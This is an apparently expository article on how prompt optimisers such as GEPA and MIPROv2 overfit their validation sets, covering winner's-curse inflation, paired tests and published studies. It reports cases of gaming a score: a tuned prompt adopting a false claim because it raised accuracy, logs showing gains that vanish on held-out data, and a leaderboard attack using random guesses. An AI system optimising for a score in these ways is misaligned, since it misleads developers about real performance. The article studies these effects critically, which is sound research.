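GEPA's proposer is never shown the validation questions, but GEPA uses validation scores to choose which instruction the proposer rewrites next. Suppose a third of the validation questions happen to be about football. A child whose new instruction includes a tip about searching for league seasons will score highest on several of them, so GEPA will often choose it as a parent. The proposer then adds to an instruction that already contains the tip, and the search moves towards the validation set's mixture of questions.

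Choosing one of 19 finished programs gives at most log₂ 19 (about four) bits of information about the validation set. GEPA makes a choice like this in every cycle, and each choice affects the text of later candidates, so the information accumulates.

GEPA's results depend a good deal on how it uses these scores to choose which candidates to rewrite. Agrawal and colleagues compared ways of choosing on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and kept the rest of the method fixed. Always rewriting the candidate with the best average raised test scores by 6.1 points over the untuned program. Keeping the best four raised them by 5.1, and GEPA's per-example method raised them by 12.4. When the search always rewrote the best candidate, it tended to find one improvement early and then use up its budget on failed attempts to refine it.

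The main tests used 150 training, 300 validation and 300 test examples on HotPotQA and HoVer, and smaller sets on some other tasks. GEPA had about the same number of program runs as MIPROv2. All the scores below are from test sets.

| Task | Qwen3 8B untuned | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini untuned | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
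| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| PUPA (hiding personal data) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench maths | 48.7 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 in all twelve comparisons, although it wrote no demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change since 2024 partly to newer models, which follow long instructions better. The abstract of their published paper also reports an average lead of 6 points over GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that retrains the model's weights.

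Some individual figures are less impressive than they look. The 12-point lead over MIPROv2 cited in the abstract is the AIME result with Qwen, where MIPROv2 scored 7 points below the untuned program and GEPA scored 4.7 points above it. The test had only 30 different problems, each attempted five times, so GEPA's gain over the untuned program amounts to a little over one problem. The 20-point gain on HotPotQA, which had 300 test questions, is much more reliable.

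More worryingly, when the researchers turned on merging with Qwen on IFBench, the test score fell to 28.2, which is 8.7 points below the untuned program. GEPA always includes the untuned program among its candidates and returns the one with the best validation average, so the returned program must have done at least as well as the untuned one on the 300 validation examples. Those examples came from a different collection than the test examples, and the test deliberately used types of constraint that the validation collection didn't contain. The researchers blame the way they divided the budget between merging and rewriting. Whatever the cause, matching or beating the untuned program on validation didn't guarantee the same result on a different kind of request.

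### Counting uses of the validation set

For any tuning run, it helps to record how many candidates were scored on the whole validation set and whether those scores affected later candidates.

| Optimiser | Full validation scores | Partial scores | What the scores decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, default settings | 19 | none | the winner |
| MIPROv2, 50 trials | 10 | 50 minibatches | which combinations to try, and the winner |
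| GEPA, HotPotQA with Qwen3 8B | at most 22 | none | which instructions to rewrite or merge, and the winner |

The GEPA figure is Agrawal and colleagues' budget of 6,871 program runs divided by the 300 validation examples. By the same calculation, their budgets allowed at most 11 full validation passes on IFBench and 40 on AIME, which had only 45 validation problems. The actual numbers were lower because runs on training examples came out of the same budget, though most of it went on validation. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 training runs to reach its best prompts.

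The number of candidates scored on the full validation set can be small. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports two GEPA runs with 100 validation examples each, in which nine candidates reached that stage on HotPotQA and three on a set of maths problems. On HotPotQA, GEPA returned the seed. Even with nine candidates, chance alone would typically have put the best about 2.6 points ahead.

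Agrawal and colleagues suggest scoring candidates on a smaller or changing subset of the validation examples to reduce the number of runs, and GEPA's software library lets users set the validation policy. A changing subset spreads the scoring over more examples, but each score is noisier and two candidates may be scored on different questions.

The count carries over when the developer starts a new run. DSPy's overview suggests running MIPROv2 again on its own output, which can improve the program. If both runs use the same validation set, the second starts from a program that already did well on those examples. Two runs of 50 trials add up to 20 full scores and 100 minibatches, and the total also includes any earlier runs the developer abandoned.

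### Learning from examples or trying many variants

An optimiser like GEPA could improve a program because its proposer learns something from the training examples, or because it tries many versions and keeps one that happens to work. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations for a related family of methods, in which a language model criticises the program's answers and then rewrites the prompt to address the criticism. The methods' inventors compare the criticism to a gradient, the signal used to adjust a neural network's weights during training.

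The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each run used 30 training and 50 validation questions and rewrote the prompt ten times. In the "naive" version, each new prompt replaced the old one whatever its score. In the "validated" version, the method wrote three variants at a time, scored them on the validation questions, and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt.

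Melcer and colleagues replaced the right answers in the training set with wrong ones and found no significant drop in test accuracy on any task. Wrong labels should have made the prompts worse if the criticism worked like a gradient. Removing the answers altogether hurt only the naive runs on the liar puzzles. The researchers think the prompts mostly picked up general advice, such as to reason step by step or to be concise enough to avoid the length limit, which doesn't depend on any particular answer. They also cite two earlier studies in which wrong or random demonstrations often worked about as well as correct ones. A wrongly accepted demonstration may therefore do less harm than its content suggests, though Melcer and colleagues didn't test demonstrations.

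Wrong labels in the validation set may matter more. They lowered test accuracy in one of the six comparisons, on the arithmetic task (p = 0.024, against a threshold of 0.025). Each setting had only five validated runs, enough to detect only very large effects, so the other five comparisons don't show that validation labels are unimportant.

Asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any data raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic questions. Feedback from the training examples did better than this on arithmetic and, in the naive runs, on the liar puzzles. A developer can check whether the examples help any optimiser by having a model write the same number of variants without seeing them, then choosing among those variants on the same validation set.

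Validation can help by rejecting rewrites that make the prompt worse, or by giving the method several chances to find a good one. With one variant per step, it can only reject bad rewrites. The most direct test of these two explanations compared 40 new naive runs on the liar puzzles with 15 validated runs for each number of variants from one to five. Validation with one variant was not significantly better than naive replacement (p = 0.44), but validation with five was (p = 0.0014). Accuracy tended to rise with the number of variants, although the correlation was weak (Kendall's τ = 0.25). This suggests that most of the benefit came from trying more prompts.

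The evidence covers one task and one model, and the researchers chose that setting because it had shown one of the largest benefits from validation. They also point out that their runs of 100 rewrites did not keep improving, as they should have if only extra attempts mattered. Rejecting bad rewrites does help in some searches. In the GEPA run described in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the last two candidates had longer prompts and scored lower on validation, so GEPA returned an earlier, shorter version.

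One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles contained a false statement. The puzzles ask who is telling the truth, and "unknown" is occasionally the right answer, but the model gave it too often. During one run, a second model checking the answers wrongly judged that a puzzle had a definite solution, and the next prompt included the claim that all these puzzles do. When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, only the section with this claim made a difference.

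Banning "unknown" makes the program miss the few puzzles where that answer is correct, but it gets more of the others right. The false instruction raised the score on both the validation and test questions because they came from the same source. It would lower the score on a collection where many more of the puzzles had no solution.

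## Why the best candidate's validation score is too high

An optimiser can report a large gain without finding a better program. Suppose it writes 30 candidates, each of which would answer exactly 70% of all possible questions correctly, and scores them on 50 validation examples. Each score has a standard error of 6.5 points, so some candidates score above 70% and others below it by chance, and the optimiser keeps the one with the highest score.

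The largest of 30 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is about 2.04 on average. Multiplying by the scores' standard deviation of 6.5 points gives about 13 points, so the winner scores about 83%. The seed program, which is also right 70% of the time, scores 70% on average. The optimiser's log therefore shows a 13-point gain, although users see no change.

The winner's inflation is its validation score minus its held-out accuracy. The overstatement is the winner's gain over the seed on the validation set minus its gain on held-out examples. Here both average 13 points, but they can differ on a particular validation set. If the seed scores 5 points below its true accuracy and the winner scores 13 points above its own, the inflation is 13 points and the overstatement is 18.

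The candidates all answer the same 50 questions, so their errors are correlated, whereas the figure of 83% assumes they are independent. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises, but this doesn't affect which candidate wins. With a correlation of 0.6, only 40% of the variance is specific to each candidate. That part has a standard deviation of 6.5 × √0.4, or 4.1 points, so the winner's expected score falls to 78%.

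| Validation examples | Standard error of one score | Winner's score, independent errors | Winner's score, errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 83% | 78% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 75% | 73% |

The number of candidates matters less than the number of examples. With 100 candidates instead of 30, the multiplier rises from 2.04 to 2.51, and the winner on 50 examples with correlated errors scores about 80% instead of 78%.

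### Comparing two programs question by question

Because two programs answer the same questions, a developer can compare their answers one question at a time. Suppose a seed and a tuned program both answer 100 validation questions:

| | Tuned program right | Tuned program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed right | 58 | 6 |
| Seed wrong | 14 | 22 |

The seed scores 64% and the tuned program 72%. They score the same on 80 questions, so the 8-point gain comes entirely from the other 20, where the tuned program wins 14 and loses 6.

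On each question, the difference between the two marks is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Write Δ for the average difference and *q* for the share of questions on which the programs disagree. The square of the difference is 1 on every disagreement and 0 elsewhere, so its average is *q*, and the variance of the difference is *q* − Δ². The standard error of the measured gain is therefore

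$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

With *q* = 0.20 and Δ = 0.08, the paired standard error is 4.4 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different questions would give 6.6 points. The paired standard error shrinks as the programs disagree less often. In the experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the variance per question was usually between 0.03 and 0.2, so a gain measured on 50 examples would have a standard error between 2.4 and 6.3 points.

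McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If the two programs were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is 5.8%, so the evidence for the tuned program is suggestive but just misses the usual 5% threshold. The same 8-point gain from 8 wins and no losses would be much stronger evidence, since eight tosses all come up heads only 0.4% of the time. Even with no losses, a program needs at least five wins on 16 examples to pass at 5%, which is a measured gain of 31 points.

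Pairing helps most when the programs make similar mistakes. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used a paired test on a machine-learning competition hosted by Kaggle. They compared the top entry in the public ranking with each of the next nine, using 8,400 examples that had played no part in that ranking. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a significant difference for only two of the nine.

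The 5% threshold in McNemar's test is meant for one candidate chosen before anyone has seen the examples. If an optimiser tested 30 candidates that were no better than the seed, and the tests were independent with a 5% chance of a false pass each, at least one candidate would pass 79% of the time. The real figure is lower because the candidates share questions and a seed, but it is still well above 5%. Testing only the winner doesn't help, because the winner is the candidate most likely to pass by luck.

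### How much of the winner's lead is real

Real candidates do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead over the others is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula for the rest, which follows from a few steps:

1. The candidates' true accuracies vary around their average with a standard deviation of *s*.
2. Each validation score is the candidate's true accuracy plus an error. One part of the error is the same for every candidate, because they all face the same questions. The other part is specific to the candidate and has a standard deviation of *e*.
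3. The shared part cancels when candidates are compared with each other. Their measured scores therefore vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of σ = √(*s*² + *e*²).
4. Let κ_K be the average value of the largest of *K* standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.04 for 30). The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then σκ_K.
5. True differences account for a share *h*² = *s*²/σ² of the variance in the scores. With normal distributions, the same share of any candidate's measured lead is real on average.
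6. The real lead is *h*²σκ_K, and the remainder is the overstatement:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

The formula holds on average when the validation set has not influenced the candidates or the program they are compared with. In the opening case the candidates all have the same true accuracy, so *s* and *h*² are 0, σ equals *e*, and the whole lead of 4.1 × 2.04 = 8.4 points is false. The table keeps the 30 candidates and correlated errors but lets true accuracy vary. Leads are in points.

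| True spread *s* | Examples | *h*² | Winner's measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.19 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.60 | 13.2 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.66 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.92 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 0.8 |

The overstatement is small when the candidates differ a lot in quality or the validation set is large. It is worst when an optimiser makes small changes to a prompt that is already good, because the candidates are nearly equal and which one scores highest is a matter of luck.

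The number of candidates doesn't affect *h*². Trying more of them increases the real lead and the false lead in the same proportion, provided the new ones are as good on average as the old ones. A longer search can therefore lead to a better program with a less accurate validation score.

A developer can estimate *e* and *s* from a log of every candidate's mark on every question. For any two candidates, the estimate of *e*² is half the variance of the difference between their marks, divided by the number of questions. If two candidates get the same overall score on 50 questions but disagree on 20% of them, the variance is 0.20, *e*² is 0.002 and *e* is 4.5 points. Averaging *e*² over many pairs gives a steadier estimate. Subtracting it from the variance of the candidates' scores gives an estimate of *s*².

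The researchers tested the formula by scoring every candidate on 600 held-out examples and using some of them as a validation set. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, with 8 to 256 validation examples, the formula's prediction of the share of the winner's lead that was real was off by 0.064 on average. The predictions were too high where a few rewrites were very bad, because the true accuracies then didn't follow a bell curve. When the share was estimated from a single run's log with 16 examples, it varied by 0.12 to 0.21 from one sample to another, so it is only a rough guide in a small search.

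Many optimisers add another source of bias by keeping a new candidate only if it beats the current program. This overstates gains even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a rewrite is truly 6 points worse than the current program and the standard error of the paired comparison is also 6 points. The rewrite looks better about 16% of the time. In those cases the comparison overestimates it by an average of about 9 points, so it appears about 3 points better than the current program. This matters in practice because, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, between 61% and 96% of the rewrites in the researchers' runs failed to improve on the program they started from.

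*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* measures the harm from choosing the wrong candidate, which is a separate problem from an inflated score. It studies searches over a learning method's settings, where the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is how much worse the current incumbent does on test data than the best earlier incumbent. It can't happen without inflation, but inflation doesn't always cause it.

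For example, suppose a search starts from a program with a true accuracy of 60%, moves to one at 70% and then to one at 66%, with a higher validation score each time. The overtuning is the 4 points lost between the second program and the third. Dividing this by the 10 points gained between the first and the second gives a relative overtuning of 0.4. If the last program had a true accuracy of 59%, the relative overtuning would be 1.1, and the developer would have done better to keep the starting program.

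### Candidates that depend on earlier scores

Everything so far assumes that the candidates don't depend on the validation set. In that case, a large number of them does limited damage. Blum and Hardt give the standard bound for *K* candidates fixed in advance, which comes from adding up each candidate's chance of a large error. With probability 1 − δ, no candidate's score on *n* examples is off by more than

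$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 400 examples and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 9.4 points for 30 candidates, 12.1 points for 3,000 and 15.2 points for three million. It grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, *K*.

The bound fails if the validation scores influence how later candidates are made. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack on a contest's ranking that uses nothing but random guesses. For a set of yes-or-no questions, it works as follows:

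1. Write *k* lists of random answers.
2. Score each list on the validation set.
3. Discard the lists that got fewer than half the answers right.
4. Answer each question by a majority vote of the remaining lists.

Each surviving list agrees with the validation labels slightly more often than chance. The vote combines these small advantages, so it scores far higher than any single list. The table gives approximate scores on 400 validation questions.

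| Random lists *k* | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 58% | 87% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt prove that the vote's false gain is at least on the order of √(*k*/*n*), compared with √(log *k*/*n*) for candidates fixed in advance. The attack needs only one round of feedback, because only its last step depends on the scores. They also ran the attack using 4,000 labels to compute the ranking and keeping 8,000 others separate. The final submission's ranking score was strongly biased upward, but its answers to the other 8,000 questions were still guesses.

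In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe the same gap in terms of the data required. Estimating *m* quantities to a fixed accuracy with plain averages takes a number of examples that grows with log *m* if the quantities are fixed in advance, but can grow in proportion to *m* if the analyst chooses them in response to earlier results. In their example, the data are pure noise. The analyst averages each of *d* attributes over *n* examples, flips the sign of those that average below zero, and adds them all up. The combined measure appears to have an average of √(2*d*/(π*n*)) standard deviations, although its true average is zero. With as many attributes as examples, that is 0.8.

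Prompt optimisers differ in how much they can overfit to the validation set. The bound for fixed candidates applies to random search and to MIPROv2, which writes its instructions and demonstrations before it uses any scores. In the earlier example, with 104,976 possible programs and 240 validation examples, the bound is 18 points however the search uses the scores.

GEPA has no such fixed list of candidates, because the scores affect which ones it writes next. Its merging step is loosely like the majority vote, since a merged program may keep some of the luck that raised both candidates' scores.

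These are worst cases, and an optimiser isn't designed to produce misleading scores. Blum and Hardt also analysed a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, in which 200 teams made about 1,800 submissions. Entrants saw their scores on 3,600 public test examples, and 8,400 others determined the final ranking. For the 50 leading submissions, the two scores differed by no more than expected from randomly dividing the data. If anything, the public scores were slightly worse.

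Blum and Hardt's suggested explanation is that an entrant who only checks whether a submission clearly beats the previous best learns little from the other scores. Each new record also makes the next lucky one less likely, so *k* useless submissions would set only about log *k* records. Their scoring rule, the Ladder, enforces this habit by withholding scores that don't clearly improve on the best so far. The contest also had 3,600 public examples, many times more than most prompt tuning uses, so this reassurance doesn't carry over to a validation set of 50.

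### When a lucky program blocks better ones

Reusing a validation set can also make an optimiser reject real improvements. Suppose the current program has a true accuracy of 70% but scored 78% on the 50 validation examples, and a new candidate has a true accuracy of 74%. If the current program's 8-point overestimate doesn't carry over to the candidate, and the candidate's own error has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the candidate will score above 78% only 16% of the time. If the current program had scored its true 70%, the candidate would have beaten it 84% of the time.

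*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calls this possible effect lock-in. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the current program's error, so if the current program's score is too high by chance, every later gain looks smaller than it is. The inflated score acts as an unintended threshold, which also keeps out harmful changes. In the same example, a candidate with a true accuracy of 66% would beat an accurate score of 70% about 16% of the time, but would beat the inflated score of 78% only about 0.2% of the time.

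The strength of the effect depends on how many of the current program's lucky answers the candidates keep. A rewrite that changes one sentence may leave the answers to 45 of the 50 questions unchanged. It would then keep most of the lucky answers, so comparing its score with the current program's would be almost fair.

The results showed some signs of lock-in. With 16 validation examples, when a change replaced an already selected program, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points under the fresh-set model. In runs that also scored every candidate on held-out examples, the share of candidates that beat the current program on the validation set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that beat it on held-out examples fell only from 50% to 16%.

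Nearly all of the apparent missed improvements in that difference were gains of less than 1.8 points, which is about one standard error of the held-out comparison. Many of these small gains may not be real. The share with larger held-out gains fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost in parallel with the share that the loop could detect.

Drawing a new validation set for every round prevents the current program's lucky score from carrying over to the next round. Researchers tried this in only one setting, with three runs, and it didn't improve the final result. It also removes the accidental protection that a lucky score gives against harmful changes. Suppose every rewrite is 2 points worse than the program it would replace, and in 30% of rounds one is accepted because it got lucky on that round's questions. After 20 rounds, the log would list about six improvements, but the program would be about 12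 points worse.

### Whether short prompts overfit less

People often reply that prompts overfit much less easily than the weights of a neural network. A network can have billions of weights, enough to memorise its training examples. A prompt is usually no more than a page or two of readable text, and most strings of words would make no sense as instructions, so it has little room for facts about particular validation questions.

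A bound based on description length makes this argument precise. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that if the result of an analysis can be written in *b* bits, there are at most 2^*b* possible results. The bound for fixed candidates then applies with *K* = 2^*b*, even if the analyst used the data to pick the result. For a prompt with a *b*-bit description, in a code chosen before anyone saw the validation set, the gap between validation score and true accuracy is at most

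$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability 1 − δ. For 100 bits, 500 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 27 points. Getting it down to 5 points would take about 14,600 examples.

One way to reach 100 bits is to count the choices made during a search. Suppose GEPA, without merging, picks 24 parents and then a winner, each time from at most 16 programs. Each choice is worth at most four bits, so the validation set can have influenced the final prompt through at most 100 bits, however long that prompt is. (The random draws and the proposer's sampling are settled without reference to the validation set, so they don't count.)

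The other way is to count the bits needed to encode the prompt's text. If a language model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), an arbitrary token takes about 15.6 bits, so 100 bits encode only six tokens. Ordinary English is more predictable, so a good code needs fewer bits for a sensible prompt than for a random string of the same length.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used a language model as the code, so prompts that are less probable under the model have longer codes. They shortened the codes by first stating in the model's input that the prompt would be about detecting hate speech. Their bound is a form of PAC-Bayes bound, which penalises a candidate for being unlikely under a distribution chosen beforehand. They tuned prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 150 to 300 examples from a dataset of online comments labelled as hate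 speech or not. In some runs the optimiser minimised the bound instead of the error.

The table shows three of the prompts. The error limits hold with 90% confidence, and the researchers recalculated them as if each prompt had used 160 examples.

| Prompt | What the search optimised | Cost in bits | Error on tuning examples | Error on test examples | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
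| "Is this hate speech?" | the bound | 25 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | the bound, with no hint about the topic | 64 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 73.4% |
| A 30-word question listing race, religion and other traits | accuracy | 120 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |

The best bound, 46.8%, is only slightly below the 50% error of a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, and the prompt's actual test error was 11.2%. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight enough to be useful by itself. They argue that many bounds in deep learning exceed 100%, while theirs stays below that with a few hundred examples. Earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues reached much tighter bounds, but with around 10,000 examples.

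The errors are consistent with shorter prompts overfitting less. The 30-word prompt did best on the tuning examples but 5.4 points worse on the test examples, while the four-word prompt did slightly better on the test examples. However, the confidence intervals for the test errors all overlapped, and the experiment covered only one dataset.

A bound that counts every possible prompt of a given length is far looser. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves one that holds for all prompts of up to *L* tokens at once. For a 100-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 500 examples, it limits the gap to more than 400 points, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 100. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points would take nearly 900,000 examples.

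Yu and colleagues also prove that such a guarantee can't be much better in general. For a vocabulary of that size, if the prompt has at least 0.4 tokens per example, there is some language model and some task for which a prompt succeeds on all the examples but fails on at least 90% of the whole task. With 500 examples, that is 200 tokens, and GEPA's prompts are often longer. However, they construct the model specially to make this happen, so the result doesn't show that real models behave this way.

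The reply about short prompts is therefore right about memorising, but it doesn't address the winner's curse. The 30 candidates in the opening case contained nothing about the validation questions. Even if each had been four words long, the winner would still have scored 78% or more.

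## How large the inflation is in measured cases

The 30 candidates in that example were hypothetical. To measure the effect in real searches, researchers have to score the chosen programs on many examples that the search never used. Litao Hu and Yutong Tang did this for several kinds of search in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026).

### A loop that rewrites its own instruction

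The main experiment used a loop in which a small language model improves its own instruction. In each of 20 rounds, the model read the current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored all four on the validation set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Every round used the same validation examples, so a full run scored up to 80 candidates on them. The models were the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from 2024.

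The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 intents (Banking77), and solving grade-school word problems (GSM8K). Each seed instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." Hu and Tang scored the seed and the final instruction of every run on 600 held-out examples.

After some exploratory runs, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses, design and statistical tests, then started a second study of 336 runs. This practice, called pre-registration, stops researchers from choosing hypotheses to suit the results. Each setting had eight runs with different random draws of examples. The failures that the model read came from a separate pool.

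| Task and model | Inflation with 16 validation examples | with 64 | with 256 | Held-out gain over the seed with 16 | with 64 | with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

With 16 validation examples, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the validation set than on the held-out examples. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not quite on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 is also the most misleading case for a developer who sees only the log, because with 16 examples validation scores rose by 12.5 points on average while the final instructions did slightly worse than the seed on held-out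 examples.

The overstatement grew as the runs went on. With 16 examples it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 examples it started at zero and reached only 1.7 points.

A larger validation set also led to better programs on TREC, where the 7B model's held-out gain was larger in all eight runs. It didn't help detectably on GSM8K, and on Banking77 there was almost nothing to gain. Each search with the larger set took about 20,000 program runs instead of 1,280, or 16 times as many.

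Hu and Tang achieved most of the 7B model's gain on TREC without any search. They wrote a 141-word instruction defining all 50 labels, which raised held-out accuracy from 37.2% to 54.5%, compared with the 20 points gained by the loops. The same instruction did almost nothing for the 1.5B model, whose loops gained more from worked examples and rules about the output format.

### A newer model and a better starting prompt

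Old models and one-sentence seeds could make the problem look worse than it is in practice, so Hu and Tang repeated the loop with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model. Starting from a one-sentence seed, the loop gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77, regardless of the size of the validation set. Nearly all of the gain came from the first rewrite.

They then started the loop from a competent instruction that one of these runs had produced. This is closer to tuning a prompt that somebody has already worked on.

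| Task | Validation examples | Gain on the validation set | Gain on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| TREC | 256 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

With 16 examples, the loops' validation scores rose by 12 to 15 points, but the loops made no real progress on either task. Hu and Tang planned four runs per setting and added four more after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory. Both batches of runs had effects in the same direction.

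### GEPA and MIPROv2

Both DSPy optimisers showed the same problem. Hu and Tang ran each five times per setting, with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and Qwen3.8-27B writing the instructions. The table compares GEPA's results after 1,000 scored program runs.

| Task | Validation examples | Gain on the validation set | Gain on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
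| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

With 16 validation examples, about half of the apparent gain on TREC was real. On Banking77 the real gain was 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.7, so it may have been zero. On GSM8K the model already scored 95%, which left little to improve, and GEPA returned slightly worse programs. With 256 examples, the validation gain on TREC was smaller than the real gain, which can happen when the validation questions happen to be easy for the seed.

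GEPA's held-out gain barely depended on the size of the validation set, because a larger set also shortened the search. Scoring one candidate on 256 examples uses about a quarter of a 1,000-run budget. Within that budget, the searches with 256 examples found only three candidates, and their proposer made about a tenth as many calls as in the searches with 16 examples.

Hu and Tang extended the comparison to 2,250 program runs to measure the effect of more search. With 16 examples, GEPA then held 91 programs, and its validation gain on TREC reached 45.0 points, while its real gain was 18.5. The same searches had already reached a real gain of 17.5 at 1,000 runs, so the extra search added about one point to the real gain and much more to the validation gain. When GEPA started from its own best program, the validation gain with 16 examples was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the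 real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively.

The winner's-curse formula predicted too little inflation for GEPA. Where the inflation was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, probably because GEPA's candidates depend on earlier validation scores.

None of this casts doubt on GEPA's published gains, which come from separate test sets.

The inflation was smaller for MIPROv2, which in these runs chose among 16 instructions in 24 trials, each on the full validation set. With 16 validation examples, its gain on TREC was 11.2 points on the validation set and 5.8 on held-out examples. With 256 validation examples, the gains were 12.1 and 11.4. MIPROv2 had the same instructions to choose from at both sizes, so the larger set helped by letting it choose a better one, which it did in all five pairs of runs. On Banking77 with 16 examples, the validation scores showed a 5-point gain, but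 the programs scored 1.6 points below the seed on held-out examples.

The first GEPA runs also hit a default limit on open files, which made model calls fail partway through. DSPy scored every failed call as a wrong answer. Hu and Tang fixed this and restarted the runs before analysing any results.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A natural remedy for false improvements is to demand more evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules in the pre-registered study:

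- The loop accepts the best candidate only if it passes McNemar's test against the current instruction at the 5% level.
- The loop picks the best candidate on one half of the validation set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- The loop uses earlier runs on the same task to estimate how good a typical rewrite is, adjusts the measured gain accordingly, and accepts the candidate if the adjusted gain is still positive.

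The table averages the four settings, with 16 validation examples and 32 runs per rule.

| Rule | Changes accepted in 32 runs | Inflation of the final program | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 69 | 16.7 | 7.2 |
| McNemar's test | 3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Choose on one half, confirm on the other | 31 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Adjust using earlier runs | 50 | 15.9 | 5.0 |

None of the three rules beat keeping whichever program scored better. McNemar's test reduced the inflation by rejecting nearly every change, including those that brought large real gains on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points with the 1.5B model and 12.3 with the 7B model. The other two rules scored 1.6 and 2.1 points lower than keeping the better scorer, and chance could explain either difference.

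In an earlier test of single decisions, the third rule beat the simple rule by 0.77 points per decision when each decision used freshly drawn examples. Lock-in may have removed that advantage in full runs, which reuse one validation set.

### Checking the result on 64 fresh examples

A small audit improved the accuracy of the reported gain more than any of these rules did. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored the seed and the current instruction on examples that the loop had never used for selection. They compared the audit's estimate of the gain with the gain on 300 further held-out examples, across 151 runs with 16 validation examples each.

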